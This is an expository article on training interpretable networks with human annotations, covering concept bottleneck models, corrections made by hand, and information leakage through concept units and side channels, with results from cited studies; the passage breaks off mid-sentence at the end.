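# Annotated datasets for training interpretable and trustworthy neural networks: methods, costs and limits

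## What annotation for interpretability adds to ordinary training labels

A supervised neural network learns from examples paired with answers, such as photographs with the names of the objects in them or film reviews marked positive or negative. In annotation for interpretability, people also label the properties of an example, the location of the evidence, or the reasoning that leads to the answer. Researchers collect these extra labels because they want networks that a person can inspect and correct, and because a network that has learned the right evidence should keep working when the camera, the hospital or the population changes. It is uncertain whether the labels achieve these aims.

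Suppose a chest X-ray in a dataset has only the label "pneumonia". A radiologist could add concept labels, which each record whether one named property is present. She might mark consolidation (fluid or pus in place of air in part of the lung) as present and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) as absent. She could add a highlight by drawing a box around the cloudy area at the base of the right lung. She could write a free-text explanation, such as "a new opacity in a patient with a fever points to infection". Or she could write out her reasoning step by step: the image is sharp enough to judge, the heart is of normal size, there is an opacity at the base of the right lung, collapse is unlikely because the lung around the opacity has not shrunk, and pneumonia is the best remaining explanation. A colleague could then add step labels by marking each step as correct or incorrect.

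None of these additions makes the others redundant. The finding identifies only what is present, the box marks only a location, and the sentence connects the evidence to the diagnosis. Only the chain shows which other diagnoses the radiologist considered and why she dropped them.

Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026), in *CheXthought*, collected several of these labels at once. They asked 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries to reason aloud over chest X-rays while tracing the regions they were describing with the cursor, and obtained 103,592 transcripts for 50,312 images. A standard radiology report condenses a reading to its conclusions, whereas the transcripts also include hypotheses, doubts and alternative diagnoses. Many of the images were read by several people, so the dataset also shows how well readers agreed on each label. On Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when readers agree no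 more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree, pleural effusion reached 0.90, consolidation 0.61 and lung opacity 0.44. Pneumonia, the only label in the imagined dataset, reached 0.30, which made it among the least dependable labels in the set.

### How the extra labels enter training

A network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. Given the X-ray, it outputs a probability for pneumonia, and a loss function measures how far that output is from the label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct answer, so a probability of 0.6 gives a loss of about 0.51 and a probability of 0.9 gives about 0.11. The training algorithm works out how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over the whole dataset many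 times. The network can learn to use any feature of the image that lowers the loss, such as the shape of a cloudy patch, or a hospital's marker in the corner of the film if sick patients tend to have it. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations* (2021) describes plain class labels as the minimum possible supervision for learning a task.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) uses a toy experiment to show that class labels can leave open which rule a network learns. The experiment used images of five by five pixels in two classes. In the first class, the four corners shared a colour and the three pixels at the top middle all differed; in the second, neither was true. Either rule alone separates the classes perfectly, so the labels don't favour one over the other. The network learned the corner rule every time. When Ross and colleagues marked the corners as irrelevant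 and penalised the network for depending on them, it switched to the other rule. This took about 1,000 annotated images, 5% of the data, or 50 if every training batch included the annotated ones.

The general form of such training is a sum of two losses, which Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, write in essentially this way:

$$L = L_{\text{task}}\big(f(x),\, y\big) + \lambda \, L_{\text{ann}}\big(\xi(f, x, y),\, e\big)$$

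Here *f* is the network, *x* the X-ray, *y* the answer "pneumonia" and *e* the annotation. The symbol ξ stands for any part of the network, or anything it produces, that can be compared with the annotation, and the second loss grows as the two diverge. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) adds a third term that discourages explanations too complicated to be useful.

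The choice of ξ depends on the type of label. For a concept label, ξ is the output of a unit reserved for that concept, such as consolidation. A concept bottleneck model computes its answer from such units alone. For a highlight, ξ is usually a saliency map, which estimates how strongly the output depends on each pixel. For written explanations and chains of steps, ξ is the text that the network generates, and the second loss is again a cross-entropy, computed over the annotator's words.

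The weight λ controls how heavily training penalizes the network for disagreeing with the annotator. At zero the formula reduces to ordinary training, and at a very high value the network would match the annotations but answer less accurately. Ross and colleagues recommend a value that makes the two terms similar in size, which was 1,000 in most of their experiments. An example without annotations adds nothing to the second term, so a project can annotate part of its data and still train on the rest.

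*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) gives two reasons why training on the sum of the two losses may fail. The saliency map may not reliably show what the network relies on, and the losses may pull the weights in different directions, so that training settles on a poor compromise. The losses do not always conflict. In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026), both fell together, and accuracy on validation images stayed comparable to that of a network trained without annotations. An unreliable map is the more serious worry because a falling loss would not reveal it.

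### Interpretability and trustworthiness

Ross and colleagues call a model interpretable if it provides explanations for its predictions in a form that people can understand, and they require an explanation to carry reliable information about the rule behind the prediction. An explanation can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

Trustworthiness is a looser term, so it helps to break it into testable properties. One is being right for the right reasons, by which Ross and colleagues mean that a model's rules generalize well and conform to what experts know about the problem. They describe a model for prioritizing pneumonia patients that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. The rule was accurate on the hospital records because asthmatic patients had received better care and fared better as a result, but it would have been dangerous to use.

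Researchers can test whether a network relies on an accidental link in its training data by breaking the link and measuring accuracy again. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) did this with pneumonia X-rays taken from two directions, with the beam entering at the patient's front or back. In the training set, 90% of the pneumonia cases came from one view, and in the test set most came from the other. The network's AUC, the probability that it scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one, was 0.76 when view and disease were unrelated and 0.20 when the link was reversed. Guessing would give 0.5, so the network ranked most pairs backwards because it had largely learned to recognise the view.

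A trustworthy network should also be calibrated about its own errors, so that about 80% of the X-rays to which it gives an 80% probability of pneumonia do show pneumonia. Labels from several readers allow a related test. Sharma and colleagues trained a model to predict, from the image alone, what share of readers would disagree about each finding. The average prediction was 36.0% and the observed average was 31.8%, but a model that output 36% for every image would have come equally close. The model did worse on individual categories. Of the nine tested, it predicted the most disagreement (39.2%) over whether an image was free of findings, which was the category where readers disagreed least (26.4%).

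The remaining property is that a user can correct the network. *What's in the Bottle* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a concept bottleneck model that classifies rooms. The model wrongly detects a bed, with a strength of 0.8, and answers "bedroom". A user sets the value for "bed" to zero and the answer changes to "living room", with no retraining. This manual change is called an intervention. On the X-ray, a radiologist would set a false "consolidation" to zero and see whether the probability of pneumonia fell. One can count how often such corrections improve the answer. A user can make them only if the network has named values that feed into its answer.

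### Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation is plausible to the degree that people find it convincing, which experimenters usually measure as agreement with human annotations. It is faithful to the degree that it reports what in fact produced the output. (Some papers, Dembinsky and colleagues' among them, also call this fidelity.)

An explanation can look convincing without reflecting how a network reached its answer. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on a public set of questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it outscored all the leading multimodal models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, using cues in the wording and structure of the questions. It also wrote visual justifications for its answers, some of which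 Asadi and colleagues judged indistinguishable from the reference explanations. The model never received an image, so the visual findings it described cannot have produced its answers.

An explanation can also be accurate but seem bad to people. If a network sorts pictures by a coloured square in the corner, a saliency map that highlights the square is accurate, but it will strike most people as a bad explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that maps from networks with such shortcuts can score very well on tests of faithfulness for this reason, so a high score is no sign that the network uses evidence an expert would accept.

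### Labels that train and labels that examine

Researchers also collect labels to examine networks that have already been trained. One tool for this is the concept activation vector, which Knab and colleagues describe as a direction among a network's internal values that corresponds to a human concept. An analyst uses it to measure how sensitive the network's predictions are to that concept, without changing the network. Wang, Li and colleagues observe in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* that the same handcrafted set of concepts can be used to probe a trained network or to provide extra supervision for a new one.

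What a good result shows depends on whether the labels were used to train the network or to examine it. If a laboratory trains a network on radiologists' labels for consolidation, the network's success at predicting consolidation shows that the training worked. If the network was trained only on the label "pneumonia" and its internal values still separate images with consolidation from images without it, the laboratory has learned something about what the network learned from the diagnosis alone. Labels that have served as a training target are much less useful as an independent check. Dembinsky and colleagues cite Goodhart's law here, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it.

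A network can also learn concepts without concept labels. Wang and colleagues trained one to form its own concepts from class labels, with extra losses that push each concept to be consistent across images and distinct from the others. It classified bird species with 74.0% accuracy, against 73.1% for an ordinary network. But the concepts have no names, so someone has to look at the images that activate each one and work out what they share. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the concepts do not fit human intuition. Annotating concepts before training gives them agreed names, which a radiologist needs in order to correct the network's prediction of "consolidation".

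### Reproducing annotations and computing by them

A network that reproduces human annotations may not rely on them to make its predictions. The method of Ross and colleagues assumes that if explanations describe the network faithfully, then forcing them to match expert knowledge should also bring its behaviour closer to that knowledge. Their results on toy images support this. On X-rays, however, networks have sometimes agreed more with the annotator without behaving better, and sometimes behaved better without agreeing more.

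Viviano and colleagues tried several remedies on the pneumonia images with the reversed views, using boxes that experts had drawn around the diseased areas. One remedy penalised saliency outside the boxes. It raised the overlap between saliency map and box from 0.10 to 0.17, where 1 would be a perfect match. AUC rose from 0.20 to 0.49, which is about chance level, so the network had stopped relying on the shortcut but had not learned a useful alternative. Another remedy trained the network to produce the same internal values for the full image as for a copy with the pixels outside the box shuffled. AUC rose to 0.68, but the overlap fell to 0.08, so ranking the two networks by overlap would have favoured the one with the lower AUC.

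Dembinsky and colleagues ran a more controlled version, with small pictures of clothing pasted onto photographs. They added a shortcut (a coloured square, a type of background or an overall tint) that matched the correct class in 50% to 95% of the training images. They used the outline of the garment as the annotation in two ways. Forcing saliency onto the garment raised the share of saliency that fell there by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on images with a randomly assigned shortcut by at most 1.6 points. Adding training copies that showed the garment alone raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points, with a smaller gain in plausibility. The same annotation can therefore mostly improve how plausible the explanation looks or mostly improve the network's behaviour, depending on how it is used in training. The second use works only when the shortcut lies outside the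 outline, because a tint that covers the whole picture also colours the garment and remains in the copy.

The X-ray transcripts gave a similar result on a much larger model. Sharma and colleagues trained two copies of a vision-language model on the radiologists' reasoning, one with the traced regions and one without. On 600 X-rays from two other collections, the tracings raised accuracy from 52.3% to 62.7%. The correlation between the model's saliency maps and the radiologists' tracings, already negligible at 0.083, fell to −0.004. The tracings therefore do not seem to have helped by making the model attend where radiologists attend, as far as saliency maps can show.

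That last reservation matters because, as *Machine Learning from Explanations* notes, many popular saliency maps fail basic sanity checks, so a poor match may reflect a flaw in the map. A more direct test is to remove the evidence and see whether the answer changes. Sharma and colleagues blacked out the region on which each diagnosis depended. The model trained on reasoning and tracings still reported the finding in 4% of cases, against 19.6% for the same model before this training and 47.4% for the medical model MedGemma 1.5. Training on the reasoning alone gave 6%, too close to 4% to tell apart, so the written reasoning probably accounts for most of the improvement. But when Sharma and colleagues asked for a reading without supplying an X-ray, every model they tested reported disease every time, including the two that had learned from radiologists.

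## Concept labels and the concept bottleneck model

A network can reproduce its annotators' labels and still compute its answer from something else. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes an architecture meant to prevent this. One part of the network turns the image into a list of concept values, and another part computes the answer from that list alone. Researchers had built face and animal classifiers this way as early as 2009, but ordinary networks soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues wanted to know whether modern networks with this design could match the accuracy of ordinary ones, and whether a person could improve the answers by correcting the concept values.

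### What counts as a concept label

A concept bottleneck model is trained on triples (*x*, *c*, *y*). For a chest X-ray *x* with the answer *y*, *c* is a list of values, usually 0 or 1, for properties such as consolidation and pleural effusion. A concept label is one entry in that list, the value an annotator assigns to one example for one property. People must agree on the property's name and meaning before training. Knab and colleagues separate choosing concepts and their meanings (semantics) from detecting them in the data (grounding). For example, two radiologists can agree on what consolidation is but disagree about whether a particular X-ray shows it.

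A class label differs from a concept label only in its role. CelebA contains about 200,000 celebrity photographs labelled with facial attributes. In *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) trained a network on CelebA to predict whether a face is young, using concepts such as grey hair. Another project could predict grey hair and use youth as one of the concepts.

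Concept labels name each concept before the network is trained, so researchers can count how often the network gets a concept wrong. They cannot do this for features found without supervision, such as the many that a sparse autoencoder extracts from a trained network, because an unnamed feature has no correct value to compare it with.

The definition is harder to apply when a concept is hidden in the photograph. If a branch covers a bird's yellow wing, nobody could tell the wing's color from the picture, which is all the network receives. The right label for "yellow wing" is then "unknown", and a dataset needs a third value to record it. CUB, the collection of bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used, records whether each attribute is visible. They ignored this information in training, so a hidden yellow wing could be labeled 1, but they set hidden concepts to 0 when they tested manual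 correction.

"Malignant-looking" meets the definition of a concept for diagnosing skin cancer, because a dermatologist can assign the label and her colleagues would understand it, but it restates the diagnosis. A network that predicts cancer because the lesion looks malignant has not explained its prediction, and nobody could correct the concept without first making the diagnosis. Koh and colleagues expect correction to be particularly useful where people can identify the concepts more easily than the answer, which seems a reasonable test for including a concept at all. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) gives dots and streaks on the skin as concepts for this task, and a clinician can look for those before deciding on a diagnosis. Identifying them still requires judgement, and the paper marks the concepts as subjective in all three skin-lesion datasets among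 the ten that researchers use most for these models.

A concept can also be true of a species but not of a particular photograph of it. If only the adult males of a species have a red throat, the label "red throat" may be right for most pictures of the species but wrong for one of a female. By the definition above, that label is an error because it describes the class and not the example. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) distinguishes class-level concepts, which are the same for all training images with the same answer, from instance-level concepts, which can differ between them.

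### From input to concepts to answer

A concept bottleneck model computes its prediction as *f*(*g*(*x*)), where *g* maps the input *x* to *k* concept values and *f* maps those values to an answer. Koh and colleagues built such models by resizing one layer of an ordinary network to *k* units and training each unit to match one concept. The concept loss adds up the mismatches between *g*(*x*) and the *k* concept labels, and the task loss measures the mismatch between the final prediction and the correct answer. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training with these losses.

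In independent training, *g* learns from the images and their concept labels, while *f* learns from the concept labels and the answers. The two parts only meet when someone uses the model, and *f* then receives *g*'s predictions in place of the true values. Sequential training also begins with *g*, but *f* learns from *g*'s predictions, errors included. In joint training both parts learn at once, by minimising

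$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{k} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

where *i* runs over the examples and *j* over the concepts. With λ near 0 this is again an ordinary network, and as λ grows very large the result approaches the sequential version.

Independent training gives *f* a clean rule from true concepts to answers, but does not prepare it for an in-between value such as 0.6 or for a concept that *g* often misses. Sequential training prepares *f* for both, but the resulting rule fits less well when a person supplies the true values. Joint training also lets the answer affect how the concepts are learned. This can raise accuracy, but the unit for "consolidation" may also encode other information that helps predict the answer, which is called leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato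 and Ortega, 2025) points out that the concept loss requires a unit to predict its concept but does not stop the unit from encoding anything else.

### The bird photographs and the knee X-rays

*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species collected from the image site Flickr. Its 312 yes-or-no attributes are based on an online tool for identifying birds and fall into 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled the attributes in each picture. According to Koh and colleagues, each attribute label came from a single worker who was not a bird expert, and one worker might call a belly red where another would call it rufous (reddish-brown). Wah and colleagues warned that attribute labels are more prone to error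 and subjective judgement than class labels.

Koh and colleagues dealt with the noise by taking a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, they gave every crow that label. They then kept only the attributes present in at least ten species, which left 112. They acknowledge that the resulting labels are wrong for some photographs, because parts of a bird can be hidden and birds of the same species can differ with sex and age.

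After the vote, every training photograph of a species has the same 112 values, so a network that recognised the species by any means could predict them all correctly. High concept accuracy on CUB is therefore weaker evidence that a network has detected a feature such as a black wing than the same accuracy would be with labels for individual photographs. Much of the research uses CUB, including 72 of the 123 papers since 2020 that Skirzyński and colleagues examined.

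The knee X-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which compiles data on people who have knee osteoarthritis or are at high risk of it. The dataset has 36,369 data points, each for one knee at one visit, from 4,172 patients. The answer is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a radiologist's rating of severity from 0 to 4. The concepts are features such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, which radiologists also graded. These are instance-level labels, so two knees with the same Kellgren-Lawrence grade can have different concept labels.

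These labels also have weaknesses. Two radiologists read the overall grade and the joint space narrowing, with a procedure for settling certain disagreements, but only one read each of the other features. The radiologists did not assess most features in people who never had a grade of 2 or more in either knee, and the researchers recorded these features as zero. A zero can therefore mean either "absent" or "not examined", much as with the hidden wings. As a result, the concepts could not separate most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees, so Koh and colleagues merged the two grades. They also dropped eight features that were absent from at least 95% of the training images, which left ten.

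### Accuracy against an ordinary network

The table gives the errors that Koh and colleagues measured on images not used in training. For the knees, the root mean square error is roughly the typical distance from the radiologists' grade, on the merged scale from 0 to 3.

| Model | Knee grade (root mean square error) | Bird species (wrong answers) | Bird species, backgrounds changed (wrong answers) |
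|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% | 48.2% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Ordinary network, concepts as a side task | 0.425 | 16.2% | not reported |

The bottleneck did not hurt performance on the knee data, where the joint and sequential versions did slightly better than the ordinary network. The sequential version matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the data. On the bird data, every bottleneck did worse than the ordinary network. The fewest errors there came from the network that predicted the concepts as a side task and did not have to base its answer on them. The concept labels were therefore evidently useful, but routing the answer through the concepts made it less accurate. The joint bottleneck's error rate was 3.7 percentage points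 higher than the side-task network's. However, a user can change a bottleneck's answer by correcting its concepts, which is not possible with the side-task network.

All the error rates on the original bird photographs may be too low. Caltech warns on the dataset's page that some of the photographs are also in ImageNet, on which Koh and colleagues' networks were pretrained.

The bottleneck models got about 3% of the bird concepts wrong. When Koh and colleagues trained a simple probe to recover the concepts from an ordinary network that had already been trained, the probe got 9.3% wrong. If the important concepts are known in advance, training on them therefore works better than looking for them afterwards.

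To test the models on changed backgrounds, Koh and colleagues cut out the birds and gave each species its own type of background in training, then reshuffled the pairings. The ordinary network had partly learned to identify species by background. The bottleneck models relied on background less, probably because many species share a concept such as black wings, so the models saw each concept against many backgrounds. The bottleneck models still got almost half of the birds wrong, and Koh and colleagues do not expect an arbitrary list of concepts to give any protection against changed backgrounds.

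They also worked out when concept labels should save data, in a simplified case where every relationship is linear. The input has *d* numbers, and both the concepts and the answer contain random noise. Let *r* be the variance of the noise in the concepts divided by the variance of the noise in the answer. Take each model's error above the unavoidable minimum. With a very large training set, the ratio of this excess error in an independent bottleneck to that in an ordinary model is at most

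$$\frac{k/d + r}{1 + r}$$

With 10 concepts, 1,000 input numbers and concepts a tenth as noisy as the answer, the bound is 0.10. If the concepts are ten times as noisy as the answer, the bound rises to 0.91 and the advantage almost disappears. Real networks are not linear, but the formula suggests that a few reliable concepts are more useful than many unreliable ones.

### Correcting a concept by hand

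Suppose a model for pneumonia has three concepts and a linear final layer. The layer multiplies each concept value by a weight and adds up the results to give a score *s*, which the function 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*s*</sup>) turns into a probability. With invented weights, the score might be

$$s = 3.0 \times \text{consolidation} + 0.5 \times \text{effusion} - 2.0 \times \text{volume loss} - 1.5$$

Volume loss, which is shrinkage of the lung around an opacity, has a negative weight because it suggests a collapsed lung rather than pneumonia. For one X-ray, *g* outputs 0.9 for consolidation, 0.2 for effusion and 0.1 for volume loss. The score is 2.7 + 0.1 − 0.2 − 1.5 = 1.1, and the probability of pneumonia is 0.75. The radiologist can see that consolidation contributed 2.7, far more than any other concept. She looks at the film, decides that the apparent consolidation is an artefact and sets the consolidation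 value to 0. The score falls to −1.6 and the probability to 0.17.

The correction changes a number inside the model and does not show that the concept causes the patient's condition. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling could still improve its prediction.

They simulated such corrections by replacing the predicted concept values with the true ones from the dataset. On the knee data, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On the bird data, they corrected one group of concepts at a time, such as all the wing colours, in random order, and had to correct several groups to get a large gain. The independent models gained most in both cases, as one would expect, since their final part had learned from true concept values.

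In the sequential and joint bird models, *f* receives raw scores rather than probabilities. A probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite score, so Koh and colleagues set a "present" concept to the 95th percentile of that unit's training scores and an "absent" one to the 5th. A joint model that passed probabilities to *f* responded better to correction, but without correction it misclassified 22.4% of the birds, compared with 19.9% for the joint model that passed raw scores.

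Correcting the concepts did not always help accurate models. A joint knee model with a low λ of 0.01 performed slightly worse when given the true concepts. Replacing the three-layer *f* of the knee models with a single linear layer also made corrections less effective, although accuracy beforehand was similar. Koh and colleagues could not explain this second result, which is inconvenient because the linear layer is the version a person can follow.

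No radiologists or birdwatchers made corrections in these experiments. The corrected bird values were the majority values for the species, so each correction gave the model information about the species that a person looking at one photograph might not have. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic. Skirzyński and colleagues propose comparing a bottleneck model after corrections with an ordinary network that gets none. This is stricter than comparing the model with itself before corrections, because on a task like bird identification the first corrections only recover the accuracy lost by using a bottleneck.

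A correct intervention can even make the answer worse. For example, in a patient without pneumonia, the three-concept model might wrongly output 0.9 for both consolidation and volume loss, while its output for effusion is 0.2. The two errors partly cancel, giving a score of −0.5 and a probability of 0.38, so the model correctly answers no. If the radiologist corrects only the volume loss, the probability rises to 0.79 and the answer becomes wrong. If she corrects both errors, the probability falls to 0.20.

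*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which correcting a given set of concepts raises the average task loss. A model may have hundreds of concepts, so users will usually correct only a few. Training a model to do well once all its concepts are right did not reliably prevent harm from correcting some of them. Combining that objective with a penalty whenever one more correction raises the loss made such corrections much rarer and less harmful, without hurting accuracy. The paper also reports more harm when the list of concepts omitted something the task required.

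### When the concept list is incomplete

Verghese and colleagues call a concept set incomplete when *H*(*Y* | *C*) > 0, which means that the answer is still uncertain even when every concept value is known. For example, a list that includes consolidation and effusion but not volume loss could leave pneumonia and a collapsed lung hard to tell apart. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) set up an extreme case in which a model had to sort CelebA faces into 256 classes using six yes-or-no concepts. Six yes-or-no concepts have only 64 combinations, so even perfect values could not separate all the classes.

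They treat the 112 bird concepts, by contrast, as a complete description of the task. This is partly a result of the majority vote, which gives every species a fixed set of concept labels. That set identifies the species unless two species share it, whereas labels for individual photographs would probably leave some doubt.

One remedy is to add units without labels next to the concept units and let the final layer use both. The added units are called a side channel, and a model with one is often called a hybrid. Koh and colleagues had already noted the drawback that the side channel may carry information about the same concept a user is trying to correct. Experiments by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues support this concern. Their hybrids were about as accurate as ordinary networks or better, but correcting concepts had little effect on the answers. Setting concepts to wrong values also did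 less damage than in the other models, so the hybrids can't have been relying on them much. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) turns this into a diagnostic test by setting concepts to wrong values and, separately, randomising the side channel.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' own solution, the concept embedding model, replaces the single number for each concept with a list of numbers, called an embedding. From the image, the model computes one embedding for the case where concept *i* is present and another for the case where it is absent. It also estimates the probability *p<sub>i</sub>* that the concept is present, and it passes on the mixture

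$$\hat{c}_i = p_i\, \hat{c}_i^{+} + (1 - p_i)\, \hat{c}_i^{-}$$

If the model gives consolidation a probability of 0.1 but the radiologist knows it is present, she sets *p<sub>i</sub>* to 1, and the final layer receives only the "present" embedding. To prepare the model for such corrections, training randomly replaces each predicted probability with the true value a quarter of the time. On the CelebA task, the model was about 5% more accurate than a network trained without concepts, and it responded strongly to corrections.

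The embeddings make the model harder to read. A radiologist can read the probability of each concept, but the final layer works from the embedding, which in one of the bird experiments had 16 unnamed numbers per concept. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues plotted the embeddings for "has white wings", birds of the same type lay close together, so the embeddings evidently held more than the colour of the wings. They see this as a richer representation of the concept and argue that the answer still depends entirely on concepts, because the labels supervise the whole embedding. Debot and Marra count the embeddings as a side channel. Their view seems better, because a user who reads "white wings: 0.9" cannot see the rest of what the final layer receives.

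This matters less in practice when the concept list is more complete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) tested several models that let extra information through. With all 112 bird concepts, every model improved when it received corrections, including some that had stopped responding to them when the list was incomplete. However, concept embedding models that had not received such corrections during training improved only minimally.

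High accuracy can hide the problem. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a model with a side channel that kept nearly the same accuracy after up to 55% of its concepts were removed. This could lower annotation costs, but it also means that the side channel was supplying the information the missing concepts would have provided. To limit this, the model is trained with dropout, which randomly disables parts of the side channel but may reduce accuracy. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead represents the statistical links between the concepts and the side channel, so that correcting a concept also updates the side channel. This addresses the weak response to corrections, but the side channel's contents remain unlabelled.

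Debot and Marra measure how much a model depends on its side channel by replacing the channel's value with one that does not depend on the image and counting how often the answer stays the same. Several leading models scored low on this test when trained for accuracy alone, in some cases even where the concepts were sufficient for the task. When they added a penalty for relying on the side channel, accuracy sometimes fell very little. In judging whether a face is young, for example, a model with a linear final layer went from 84.94% to 84.75% accuracy, and its largest weights moved from unnamed units to concepts such as grey hair.

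The penalty worked less well when the answer depended on combinations of concepts. Suppose the answer is yes when exactly one of two concepts is present. No linear layer can compute this from the two values, so the model has to put "the first without the second" and "the second without the first" into its side channel, even though the concept list is complete. Debot and Marra found the same difficulty when the task was to add two handwritten digits. Models with a linear final layer were accurate only if they relied almost entirely on the side channel, and those that didn't use it were very inaccurate. Models with a neural network as the final layer could be accurate using the concepts alone, but a user can't follow how the network combines them.

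## Why a labelled concept unit may carry other information

A model without a side channel can still pass unlabelled information to its final layer through the concept units themselves. A unit trained to predict the label "yellow wing" can do so accurately on new photographs while its value also encodes other information. Its training and accuracy therefore don't establish that the value means only "yellow wing", although the usual argument for trusting the unit assumes they do.

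### Two scores that both round to yellow

Suppose a model has to tell apart two equally common species, A and B, which both have yellow wings. The unit outputs 0.71 for every bird of species A and 0.74 for every bird of species B. Both values round to 1, so concept accuracy is perfect. But the final layer receives the unrounded numbers and could compute

$$s = 400 \times (\text{yellow wing} - 0.725)$$

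and turn *s* into a probability of species B, as in the pneumonia example. The score is −6 for species A and 6 for species B, which gives probabilities of 0.002 and 0.998. The model identifies every bird from a concept that does not distinguish the two species.

Joint training encourages a labelled concept unit to carry other information. If the unit gave 0.74 for both species, the final layer could do no better than chance, and the task loss would be 0.69 per bird. Lowering the value for species A to 0.71 adds only 0.02 to the average concept loss and removes almost all of the task loss. Values closer to 1 would not prevent this if the final layer receives raw scores, because probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9999 correspond to raw scores of 6.9 and 9.2, which are easy to separate.

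Now suppose a user sees a bird of species A, confirms that its wing is yellow and sets the unit to 1. The score rises to 110 and the model predicts species B with near certainty, which is wrong even though the user labelled the wing correctly.

### Evidence from knees and digits

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* gave early evidence of this in practice. The experiment trained models on the knee X-rays with only one of the ten concepts at a time, and compared them with an "oracle" that predicted the severity grade from the radiologist's own value for that concept. A model that used only the concept should have done about as well as the oracle. But the oracle's error was 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept, while jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50. The joint model's error with all ten concepts was 0.42, so a single unit was carrying most of the information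 the model needed.

Independently trained models stayed close to the oracle, and the paper suggests that independent training may be the only variant that works as intended. It also describes sequential models as similar to the oracle, but their error was lower than the oracle's for nine of the ten concepts, by up to 0.09, which suggests some leakage in these models too.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that concept units can leak extra information under sequential training. Their task was to tell odd from even handwritten digits using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They excluded all fours and fives, so the true concept values were the same for every image and a classifier using them could do no better than chance. A sequentially trained model still reached 69% accuracy, although its concept part was trained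 without the odd/even labels.

An "is a 4" unit can carry other information because its probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not a 4". Two digits that are clearly not fours can lie at different distances from this boundary and so get different probabilities. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the unit's output followed the main direction in which the images varied, and that this direction alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

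A second experiment used meaningless concepts, defined by cutting the space of pixel values at random. With 100 such concepts, the predicted probabilities separated odd from even digits with 92% accuracy, compared with 78% for the true yes-or-no values. An accurate concept model is therefore weak evidence that its concepts matter to the answer. For example, a predicted probability of "increased tremors" could be a good guide to Parkinson's disease even if tremors and the disease are not closely linked in the data.

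### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define leakage by comparing predicted concept values with true ones. Their concepts-task score for concept *i* is

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here *H*(*y*) is the uncertainty about the answer, and *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. In the example of the two species, the true label "yellow wing" gives no information about the answer, but the predicted value determines it, so the score is 1. A companion score measures how much more information two predicted concepts share than their true values do.

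Leakage may not show up in concept accuracy at all. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on synthetic images of simple shapes, with different weights on the concept loss. Both models predicted almost all concepts and answers correctly. When the researchers gave each final layer the true concept values, one did as well as a layer trained on true values from the start, while the other was 67 percentage points less accurate. Across many models, the concepts-task score tracked this drop in accuracy fairly well, with a correlation of 0.72 on the bird photographs and 0.49 on skin lesions.

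A model leaks if it gets worse when someone corrects its concepts, but a model that improves may also leak. Parisini and colleagues found that in some concept embedding models, the embedding selected by the true concept value held more information about the answer than the alternative embedding did. Correcting a concept in such a model therefore also gives the final layer extra information about the answer.

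A low leakage score can also be misleading. Skirzyński and colleagues measured leakage in four architectures, training each once. One scored almost zero (0.0017, against 0.0523 for a standard bottleneck) because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts.

### A penalty on extra information

The concept loss would let a unit encode the whole image, as long as it also predicted its concept, so Almudévar and colleagues add a penalty:

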